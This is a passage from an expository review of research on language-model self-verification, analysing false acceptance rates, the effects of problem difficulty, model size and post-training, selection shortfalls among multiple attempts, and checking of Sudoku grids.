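Two wrong solutions to the same problem show the difference. The problem is to find the probability that two people, each picking one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 cases in 36) or both pick 2 (one case in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2, and its later steps all followed from that mistake, giving 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B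 accepted this answer and repeated the false claim that both primes had to be odd.

So Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem, and did so when the solution it was given was obviously broken. When the wrong solution was tidy, the model followed it instead. This is a problem for self-verification, because a strong model's own wrong solutions are mostly tidy.

It also means that filtering helps weak solvers most. On mathematics problems with average pass rates between 70% and 80%, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. In another test on the same problems, Qwen3-4B solved 93.8% alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier, about the same as the 95.2% GPT-4o solved by itself. The strongest solvers gained at most about 10 points from filtering at any level of difficulty.

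### What the lack of a trend can hide

The effect of the solver complicates the finding that false acceptance doesn't rise with difficulty, because the mix of solvers producing the wrong answers changes as problems get harder. A strong solver may get all 64 attempts right on an easy problem, so the wrong answers come only from weaker solvers, but on a hard problem the strong solver produces wrong answers too.

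Suppose there are two solvers, and the verifier always accepts 32% of the weak solver's wrong answers and 83% of the strong solver's, however hard the problem is. On an easy problem, all four wrong answers come from the weak solver, so the verifier accepts 32% of them. On a hard problem that the weak solver never gets right, eight wrong answers come from the weak solver and four from the strong one, so the verifier accepts 49% of the twelve. The measured false acceptance rate rises by half, although the rate for each solver stays the same.

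Zhou and colleagues found no such rise, possibly because a given solver's wrong answers become easier to reject as problems get harder. A model working beyond its competence may write solutions with more obvious errors. Alternatively, the mix of solvers may have changed less than in this example. The pooled results can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhou and colleagues also plotted results for three individual solvers, measuring difficulty by each solver's own pass rate, but on wrong answers they again report only that stronger solvers' mistakes are harder to reject.

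Most models, then, don't accept noticeably more wrong answers on harder problems when they verify a mixture of other models' answers. A model may still accept more of its own wrong answers as problems get harder. The grid of 15 solvers and 15 verifiers contains 15 cells in which a model judged itself, but the researchers don't analyse those cells separately or sort them by difficulty. There is some reason to expect more wrong answers to be accepted in those cells than on average, because the study of medical images described earlier found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own.

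The researchers also limited "hard" to problems with average pass rates between 10% and 30%, some of which the strongest models usually solve.

#### Models that reason at length

The study's two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, write a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, and they behaved differently from the other models. They rejected wrong answers less often on harder problems in all three subjects, which is the pattern people expect. Like the other models, they also accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems.

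The changing mix of solvers may exaggerate this rise, but it can't explain why the reasoning models differed from the rest, because both groups judged answers from the same solvers. The difference is more likely due to long reasoning, which lets a verifier solve the problem properly. On easy problems it finds the right answer and notices that the candidate doesn't match, an advantage it loses on hard ones.

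This evidence comes from two models of one family, but it may be a better guide to current systems than the main result because most leading models now reason at length. Someone testing a reasoning model should therefore not assume that its false acceptance rate on moderately hard problems will be the same on harder ones.

The other checks supported the main findings. On mathematics problems, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, also accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder and more wrong answers as solvers got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same two trends whether prompted to solve the problem first or to grade the solution step by step.

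### A model judging its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested self-verification directly, though not by level of difficulty. They gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each one briefly and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw the question and its answer again and had to reply with only Y or N to say whether the answer was correct.

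Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, or about 91% of all its answers. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy from 75.5% to about 82%. If Gemma got only 10% of the questions right and the two acceptance rates stayed the same, only about 14% of the accepted answers would be correct.

A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones on a similar test. The tendency to say yes varies, though. When Gemma labeled how one sentence relates to another, it endorsed 55% of its right labels and 34% of its wrong ones on pairs where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. It was no longer inclined to approve everything, but it was also much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

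#### Plausible and implausible mistakes

The researchers then took 1,929 of the trivia questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each: a plausible one, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma judged these alongside its own original answers, and the prompt no longer indicated whose answer was being judged. In the table, as in the last section, d′ measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, and a negative c indicates a leaning towards acceptance.

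| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The last three rows can be compared directly because they cover the same questions, and across them Gemma's judgement got worse as the wrong answers got more plausible. The first row is harder to interpret. Gemma's own wrong answers exist only for questions it got wrong, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to all the questions, most of which Gemma could answer. Rejecting a wrong answer is easier if you know the right one, so the difference between 59% and 31% reflects both how plausible the answers were and what Gemma knew about the questions.

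Kumaran and colleagues read the c column as a sign that Gemma leans towards accepting answers mainly when they are hard to judge. That may be so, but c measures the threshold from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, which moves when the wrong answers become less plausible. Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, which suggests that its threshold stayed roughly the same while the wrong answers became less plausible.

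This is one way difficulty can raise or lower false acceptance. A model will accept more of its wrong answers on hard questions than on easy ones if its mistakes on the hard questions look more plausible to it, and fewer if those mistakes are closer to wild guesses.

#### What the model's internal signals reveal

The probabilities Gemma assigned to the words in its wrong answers did not help predict which of those answers it would later endorse. Its stated confidence was a better guide. The researchers take this to mean that judging a finished answer draws on something partly separate from producing it, much as people can recognise that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one.

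They looked for this signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to check it, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether Gemma would output Y or N. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen endorsed answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.99 over all answers and 0.96 among the wrong ones. Combining the answer's probability with stated confidence scored only 0.72 among the wrong ones.

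So Gemma's verdict on a trivia answer is largely settled by the time it reaches the end of that answer. The classifier learned to predict this verdict, which is often mistaken. Its output had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct, so the result doesn't mean that the model contains a more accurate judgment than the one it gives.

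The researchers found one sign of extra knowledge when they asked Gemma for its answer again after the check. It changed about half of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which ones, but a classifier trained on the same activations did somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.61 on 856 cases. The equivalent score on the sentence-labelling task was 0.86.

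To test whether Gemma uses this signal, the researchers replaced the internal representation of each answer word with an average over other questions. This reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so Gemma could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Restoring only the original activations at the line break, in one middle layer, raised d′ to 0.89. Removing the line-break activations alone had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

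They also tested whether the signal merely tracks how hard the question is. They sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate a pass rate, then trained another classifier to predict that rate from the activations. The two classifiers relied on almost perpendicular directions, and they concluded that the signal is not a stand-in for difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most pairs of directions in a space with more than 5,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from one question to the next. A more direct test would be to group the questions by pass rate and compare how often Gemma endorsed its wrong answers in each group.

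### How much it helps to be able to solve the problem

If verifiers reject correct answers because they can't solve the problem, a better solver ought to make a better verifier. Across all problems together it does. Zhou and colleagues found a strong and nearly straight-line relation between how often a model solved problems and its balanced accuracy as a verifier. When they divided the problems by difficulty, the relation held only in the middle. These are approximate figures for mathematics:

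| Average pass rate of the problems | How often the verifier solves them | Its balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B 40%, Qwen3-32B 60% | About 70% for both |
| 40–50% | One model 50%, Qwen3-32B 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

Over the wider band of hard problems, with average pass rates from 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65% as verifiers got stronger. In the other two subjects it hardly changed. On hard language-reasoning questions it was below the 50% expected from guessing, because of the three-option questions described in the last section.

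The researchers attribute the levelling off to the difficulty of the problems. Even their best verifier solved no more than about 60% of them, and they argue that verification only becomes reliable above some higher level of solving ability. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If Qwen3-32B ignored the candidate's argument, solved the problem again and accepted only a matching answer, it would accept about 60% of correct answers. If it also rarely repeated another model's mistake, it would reject nearly all the wrong ones, and its balanced accuracy would approach 80%. The same method would give Qwen2.5-72B about 70%, which is what it scored. So Qwen3-32B, the stronger model, seems to fail to use all its solving ability when it checks answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the sum of two primes.

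A bigger verifier may add little on hard problems. Filtering with GPT-4o and with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each improved accuracy by 10 points or less on the hardest problems. On language-reasoning questions, both accepted more than half of the strongest solver's wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did.

#### Judges that got the question wrong

A more direct approach is to ask each judge the question first, then compare its verdicts on questions it answered correctly with its verdicts on those it got wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, did this with 11 judges and answers from three mostly weaker models. They report F1, a score that combines precision with the true acceptance rate. These are the results for four of the judges on college-level exam questions:

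| Judge | F1 where the judge answered correctly | F1 where it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86% | 55% |

Judges' low F1 scores on questions they can't answer may make them look more helpless than they are. F1 includes precision, so it falls when fewer of the candidates are correct, and weaker solvers usually fail the questions that a strong judge fails. The verifier from the last section accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 88% when four in five candidates are correct and 42% when one in five is. A difference almost as large as those in the table can therefore appear without any change in judgement. This would also explain why the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, has the best score in the last column. Many of the questions it fails are ones the solvers get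 right, so more of the candidates for those questions are correct.

To address this problem, Lin and colleagues measured the relation again while holding constant whether the candidate was correct. On the three datasets in their main analysis, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was positive in all 33 combinations of judge and dataset, but it was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never reached 0.5. They conclude that judging is largely independent of answering. The correlation may be weak partly because the judges lean towards "correct". A judge that accepts nearly everything gives much the same verdicts whether or not it can answer the question.

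The same leaning toward acceptance can look like evidence that false acceptance rises with difficulty. The share of answers that the judges accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 1 to 7 percentage points on school word problems and by 11 to 22 points on the exam questions. But the solvers got few of the word problems wrong, so the excess there would have been small even for a judge that accepted everything.

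The judges also did not reliably use their ability to solve a question when judging answers to it. The prompt told them to solve each question independently first, but on exam questions they had answered correctly, their scores for judging wrong candidates ranged only from 0.46 to 0.75, with Llama 3.1 405B at around 0.6. Adding the judge's own earlier answer to the prompt as a reference raised these scores to between 0.78 and 0.97. When that earlier answer was wrong, the reference made the judge's verdicts worse, because the judge rejected correct answers that didn't match it. Overall, the reference helped on the exam questions only for judges that could answer more than about half of them.

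In self-verification, this method amounts to comparing two of the model's own attempts, so on a problem beyond the model's competence, it has the same weakness as solving the problem again.

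## Compare models of different size and training

Larger models and models trained to reason at length solve more problems, but it is less clear whether size or this training makes a model better at checking its own answers. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-verification grows with the amount of computation used to train a model, while Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models gain almost nothing from it. These results may not conflict, because the two groups measured the benefit differently and tested different kinds of model.

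### Base models

Song and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions or reasoning, to keep that later training from affecting the comparison. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (1,320 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems), then gave one verdict on each answer. The researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers the model scored well.

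In percentage points, the gain showed no trend with training computation. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models with two ways of asking for the verdict:

| Parameters | Gain when the model reasons, then scores the answer from 1 to 10 | Gain when the model only gives a probability that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 1.5 billion | 2.8 points | 5.3 points |
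| 7 billion | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 72 billion | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |

The relative gap, which accounts for how much room is left for improvement, rose steadily when the models reasoned before scoring. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in training computation raises the relative gap by about the same amount, though that amount differs between model families.

The relative gap can rise while the gain stays flat. Two extra points remove about 3% of the errors of a solver that is right 30% of the time, and 10% of the errors of one that is right 80% of the time. The larger models removed a bigger share of their remaining errors, which is useful. But this doesn't show that they were better judges, because the relative gap also rises when the same verifier judges a better solver.

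The smallest models mostly gained nothing from self-verification. Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter models and Llama-2 7B had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method of checking, although they could solve some of the problems. The 3.4-point gap in the table is an exception, so the minimum size needed to benefit depends partly on how the tester asks the model to check.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold in models that learn from their own feedback. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model frequently revised correct solutions into wrong ones. A model with 4 billion parameters got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters, but couldn't learn to solve puzzles with six to eight from its own feedback. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to their performance with an answer key. Other groups have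 reported gains in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold probably varies with the task and the model family.

Passing such a threshold doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six newer models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on GSM8K, and a simple self-check didn't raise accuracy for any of them. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points. The larger models' losses were small enough to be chance, probably because those models already solve most of these problems, which leaves a check little to fix.

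#### Changing one role at a time

When a model checks its own answers, increasing its size changes both the solver and the verifier. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing different solvers and verifiers from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gain from verification was greater with a larger verifier and smaller with a larger solver, when the other model was held fixed. These effects oppose each other in self-verification, which would explain why the gain in points shows no clear trend with model size.

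The researchers say a larger solver's errors are harder to detect. Some of the drop could also occur because a better solver leaves fewer errors to remove.

Measuring the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts avoids this problem. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used one verifier, GPT-4o mini, to check GSM8K answers from solvers of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The verifier accepted a larger share of the wrong answers as solver size increased, though the rise levelled off over the three largest solvers. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found about strong solvers.

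However, the 32-billion-parameter solver gave only 67 wrong answers, and the problems it still failed are likely to be hard for the verifier too. Faulty reference answers also matter more as solvers improve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 problems have a wrong reference answer. If a solver makes 500 real errors, those 10 hardly affect the result. If it makes only 20, its correct answers to those 10 problems make up a third of the answers marked wrong, and a good verifier will accept most of them.

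### Models with further training

Lu and colleagues report results for 16 base models and 21 with post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. Their results on how self-verification varies with model size and solving ability come from the 21 post-trained models, which belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1, so they are not entirely separate from the others.

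Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. The nine datasets covered mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic knowledge.

Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Self-verification yielded a smaller gain than verification by a model from the same family or a different one, and better solvers gained no more from it than worse ones. Within each family, larger models consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but their false acceptance rates varied less consistently with size and often rose.

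The rise in verdict accuracy is weak evidence that stronger models judge themselves better. A stronger model produces more correct answers, so a verifier that accepts most answers will be right more often even if it is no better at spotting errors.

#### What post-training changes

Lu and colleagues compared 12 Qwen base models with the post-trained models of the same two families. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, both families rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. Both became better at judging answers from other families, and Qwen3 improved more.

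*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) also found that as models got better at solving problems during training, their self-verification did not improve to match, even on the same task.

Lu and colleagues think that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. They tested this by comparing embeddings of solutions from 12 models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted. When the two models came from different families, the gain from verification also fell as their solutions became more similar.

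A strong model also makes fewer errors than the many much weaker solvers outside its family, and its errors are usually harder to see. Comparing self-verification with judging every outside solver therefore mixes the effect of resemblance with the effect of these differences in errors. The test on medical images in *Verification Mirage* separated the two effects, and models still favoured their own errors, so at least some of the effect probably comes from judging one's own work.

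### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies find that better solvers do not gain more percentage points from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues present their result as an apparent contradiction of Song and colleagues' earlier one, but Song and colleagues found growth only in the relative gap, while Lu and colleagues' measure, verifier gain, is in percentage points.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from a separate check, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained a little. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer families already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to add. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

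The search shows that the newer models write as if they are checking their work, but not that the checks catch anything. Longer solutions are also more likely to contain a word like "wait". If these checks had already removed the errors that a second check would find, they should often change a wrong answer to a right one.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined cases where eight reasoning models reached an answer, kept reasoning and then answered again. In over 90% of these cases, the second answer confirmed the first, whether it was right or wrong. The share of cases where a wrong answer became right was mostly under 2%. The models also rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful.

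*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports similar results for R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Both often add a checking phase after giving an answer. R1 corrected only five failed answers this way, and all five were formatting corrections.

So a check after the answer adds little even when it happens inside the solution. This suggests that a separate check may fail for the same reason as an internal one, because the model tends to confirm what it has already concluded. Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could still hold for checks made before the model reaches an answer. If a model corrects a wrong sign at that stage, neither of the studies of second answers would count the correction.

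A more direct test would use one model that can solve problems with or without long reasoning, such as Qwen3, and measure how much a separate check adds to each kind of solution. Comparing the four families can't settle the question because Qwen3 and DeepSeek differ from the older models in many other ways, including how many errors they leave for the check to find.

### Picking a correct answer from several attempts

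*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026 workshop) measures how often a model can pick out a correct answer from its own attempts. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At least one attempt was correct on 47 problems (54.7%). Using its own judgement, the model chose a correct answer on 36 (41.9%).

Jain calculates that this recovers 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt solves about 35% of the problems, or about 30. A perfect judge would have added 17 problems, and GPT-5.4-mini's own judgement added about six. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. Sunkaraneni and colleagues recovered 85% on harder mathematics problems by combining verdicts with head-to-head comparisons, so the low figures may be due as much to the method of choosing answers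 as to the models.

The stronger solver had the larger selection shortfall, and Jain concludes that the shortfall widens with capability. Two model families and 86 problems are too few to show such a trend. GPT-5.4-mini's shortfall was 11 problems, or 12.8 points, and the margin of error runs from about 7 to 21 points, so another model's shortfall would have to be very different for the difference to be clear. Outside verifiers made even smaller differences. A stronger verifier from another family added 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one took away 2.3 points (two problems).

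#### The shortfall depends on the pass rate

Even a clear difference between two models would not show that the stronger one is a worse judge. The example verifier from earlier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. It could judge eight attempts at each problem, with the final answer picked at random from those it accepts.

| Solver's pass rate | At least one correct answer in eight | Picked answer is correct | Shortfall |
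|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 6 points |
| 10% | 57% | 14% | 43 points |
| 30% | 94% | 39% | 55 points |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 69% | 31 points |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 93% | 7 points |

The verifier is the same in every row. As the solver improves, the shortfall first grows, because the chance that at least one attempt is correct rises faster than the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. Later it shrinks, because almost every attempt is correct. A stronger model can therefore have a larger shortfall than a weaker one on a hard test and a smaller shortfall on an easy test.

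Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found that the shortfall also widened as models made more attempts, since extra attempts can only raise the chance that at least one is correct. With 128 attempts per problem and the best scoring method the researchers tried, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell an average of 14.3 points short across tests of mathematics, code and puzzles.

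They also tested whether more checking would close the gap. For each pair of a correct and a wrong answer, they repeated the whole scoring procedure 20 times and counted how often the wrong answer scored higher. If that happens about half the time, the scores are noisy, and averaging more of them will help. If it happens nearly every time, the model has a consistent bias towards the wrong answer, and averaging more scores only makes the error more consistent. More checking reduced the noise, but the consistent errors fell at first and then levelled off. By extrapolation, they estimate that consistent errors would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining errors.

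A much more capable model had the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each command-line task and then compared summaries of the attempts. Its score levelled off about 9 points below what it would have got by always choosing the best attempt. This result doesn't show whether the shortfall grows or shrinks with capability, because the tasks and the number of attempts differ from those in the tests of the smaller models.

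#### Cases where the stronger model has less to gain

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared Qwen coding models of different sizes on the same programming tasks. The accuracy of a single attempt often changed a lot with size, but the chance of finding a correct program among many attempts changed much less, so the smaller models had more to gain from a good way of choosing. In one comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each task, chose between them using the task's visible tests, and solved 62.7% of the tasks in one benchmark, against 56.6% for a single attempt by a model with 32 billion. Running tests is a much better check than a model's own verdict, so this result shows the possible gain from choosing well, but not how much of that gain self-verification would achieve.

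*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) gives another example, but uses a majority vote instead of the model's judgement. On 500 college-level exam questions with 32 attempts each, the vote fell 22.4 points short of a perfect choice among the attempts for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 points short for the newer Qwen3-4B. The questions were multiple choice, so a model whose guesses vary widely will include the correct option among 32 attempts largely by chance.

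The opposite happened on the graduate-level science questions in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*. A perfect judge could have added 3 points to Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy but less than 1 point to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B's, because the smaller model gave the same answer throughout 94% of its sets of five attempts. The possible gain from a judge can depend more on how much a model's attempts vary than on how good the model is.

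### The same problems, or equally hard ones

Most of these studies gave every model the same problems. That is the right design for choosing a model for a particular kind of task, but a poor one for finding out whether checking improves as much as solving, because the same problems are easier for a stronger model, and most models check better on problems that are easier for them.

Suppose a small and a large model each attempt the same 100 problems once, and judge their own answers equally well at any given level of difficulty. Each accepts 40% of its wrong answers on problems it solves 90% of the time, and 80% on problems it solves 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that false acceptance rose with difficulty in the two reasoning models they tested, though not in most of the others.

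| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it usually solves | 30 | 90 |
| Problems it rarely solves | 70 | 10 |
| Expected wrong answers | 66 | 18 |
| Share of wrong answers it accepts | 78% | 60% |

The large model appears to judge its own work much better only because fewer of the problems are hard for it. If 70 of the 100 problems were ones it rarely solves, it would accept 78% too. People tend to give stronger models harder work, so the figure from a shared benchmark would be too optimistic for the work those models do.

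This effect should have made the stronger models in the study by Lu and colleagues accept fewer of their own wrong answers, but they accepted more. The rise in false acceptance is therefore harder to dismiss, although faulty reference answers could still explain some of it. The finding that larger models reject fewer correct answers is less certain, because easier problems alone would produce it.

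The alternative is to choose problems separately for each model, so that every model has about the same pass rate on its own set. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of how reasoning goes wrong in logic puzzles, kept only the difficulty levels at which a model solved between 30% and 90% of the puzzles, so that each model had enough successes and failures to compare. No level suited every model, because Qwen3-14B solved more than 90% at every level, while Llama3-8B fell below 30% on the harder ones. The paper acknowledges that these limits are arbitrary, and they exclude the problems beyond a model's competence.

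*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models can be trained to choose problems based on more than general difficulty. The researchers trained Qwen models to decide which problems to attempt and which to hand to another model. They then estimated pass rates from 32 attempts at each problem, both for the Qwen model itself and for OLMoE, an unrelated model. A Qwen model's decisions correlated with its own pass rate at 0.22 to 0.32 when OLMoE's pass rate was held constant, but with OLMoE's pass rate at only 0.04 to 0.09 when its own was held constant.

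Matching models by pass rate means that they judge different problems. When each solves 10% of its set, a large model may be working on olympiad questions and a small one on school algebra, so a difference in how well they check could come from the subject or the length of the solutions. A tester with the resources should compare models both on the same problems and at matched pass rates, by running every model on one pool that covers a wide range of difficulty and reporting each model's acceptance rates by its own pass rate.

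None of these studies compared how often models of different sizes accept their own wrong answers when the models have the same low pass rate.

#### Correcting for accuracy with statistics

Another way to compare models fairly is to use a measure that allows for how hard each one finds the task. Psychologists use such a measure, called M-ratio, to judge how well people's confidence in their answers matches whether they are right. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) explains how it applies to language models. M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. The ordinary d′ measures how well the model does the task, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's does. An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence uses all the information behind its answers, and 0.7 means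 that some of it is lost.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. All three scored below 1 throughout. GPT-5's ratio was 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's and 0.09 higher than Mistral's on one task, and it was also the highest on another. This suggests GPT-5 was both more accurate and better at judging itself, but we can't tell from three models from three companies whether size or training made the difference.

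Rankings like this may not be stable. M-ratio assumes a choice between two options, so for open-ended questions *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used a different measure that also corrects for accuracy. Among four models, the less accurate a model was, the better it at first seemed to be at recognizing when it was right, without exception. After a change that raised every model's measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points, Mistral fell from first to third on this measure, and the pattern disappeared on one of the two question sets.

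*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that larger models generally judge themselves better. It cautions that the evidence comes from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, or from commercial ones of unknown size, on tasks that don't overlap. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found no consistent improvement in self-verification with size, and models from the same family behaved alike. The effect of size can also be modest when every verifier judges the same material. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models came within about 10 points of the leading ones in balanced accuracy.

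#### Problems that a model never solved

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it on problems beyond its competence. The model had failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 51 AIME problems used, which puts its pass rate on each below about 0.3%. The model met none of the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance, and they cancelled a planned run with a larger model.

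They then claimed that the same limit applied to models of up to 72 billion parameters. As evidence, they measured the probability each model gave to a fixed final answer after reading either a valid solution or a corrupted one, and found the two probabilities nearly equal at every size. But a reviewer pointed out that the corrupted solutions still contained that answer, so a model could copy it, and the test could not show whether the model had detected the bad reasoning.

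New tests showed that models did respond to corrupted reasoning at every size the researchers could confirm. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, models trained to follow instructions separated valid from corrupted solutions about five times as well as base models did. The researchers partly withdrew the broader claim but kept the result for the small model. They had chosen the 51 problems because the smallest model couldn't solve them. The larger models may have been able to solve some, so the later tests don't measure how well each model judges problems beyond its own competence.

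## Compare kinds of task

Equations, Sudoku puzzles and logical satisfiability problems contain everything needed to check a proposed answer. A satisfiability problem asks for true-or-false values that make a set of statements true together. Suppose the statements are "a or not b", "b or c" and "not a or not c", and the proposed answer is that a and b are true and c is false. Reading each statement once is enough to confirm that the answer works. Finding such values can mean trying every combination, and each extra letter doubles the number of combinations, so 30 letters give more than a billion.

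Other questions don't contain the means of checking their answers. A model without web access can confirm who wrote a novel only by recalling the author, and if it can do that, it could have answered the question. Specialist science questions are often like this, since the hard part is knowing facts such as how a particular compound behaves. So are questions about images. Checking an answer that a scan shows fluid around the left lung means examining the left lung, which answering also required.

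Davidson and colleagues say that puzzles and equations give a checker a computational advantage. They distinguish this from a factual advantage, which comes from recognising an answer one couldn't recall, and an aesthetic advantage, such as telling a fine poem from a dull one without being able to write either.

### Sudoku, where few models could do the check

Song and colleagues gave their base models 288 small Sudoku puzzles, each a 4 by 4 grid with one solution. Every row, column and 2 by 2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4 once, so checking a grid means making 12 short comparisons and confirming that the original digits are unchanged. The prompt explained these rules and included an example check, and the models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

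| Model | Accuracy of all its grids | Accuracy of the grids it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, which nearly tripled its accuracy and far exceeded its gain on school mathematics. Only the largest models gained much, and not all of them did. Filtering halved Llama-3 70B's accuracy, and Llama-2 70B's own check rejected essentially every correct grid.

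The small models produced few correct grids, which limited how much they could gain from verification but did not rule out a gain. Qwen-2 72B rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, so if all the puzzles were equally hard, it must have accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as readily as wrong ones. A verifier that good would have raised Qwen-2 7B from 2.1% to about 7%. The 7B model gained nothing from its own verdicts because it judged the grids poorly.

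A check that takes little computation therefore doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. Even with Qwen-2 72B, about three in four of the grids it accepted were wrong, whereas a short program would have made no mistakes. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues guessed that models' training data contains many worked checks of mathematics but few of Sudoku. That would also fit GPT-4's rejection of nearly every valid graph colouring in the earlier puzzle experiments.

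The theory that makes Sudoku look like a perfect test describes how quickly the work of solving grows as the grid gets larger. It implies little about a 4 by 4 grid, which most people can fill in within a minute or two.

### Which tasks gain from a check

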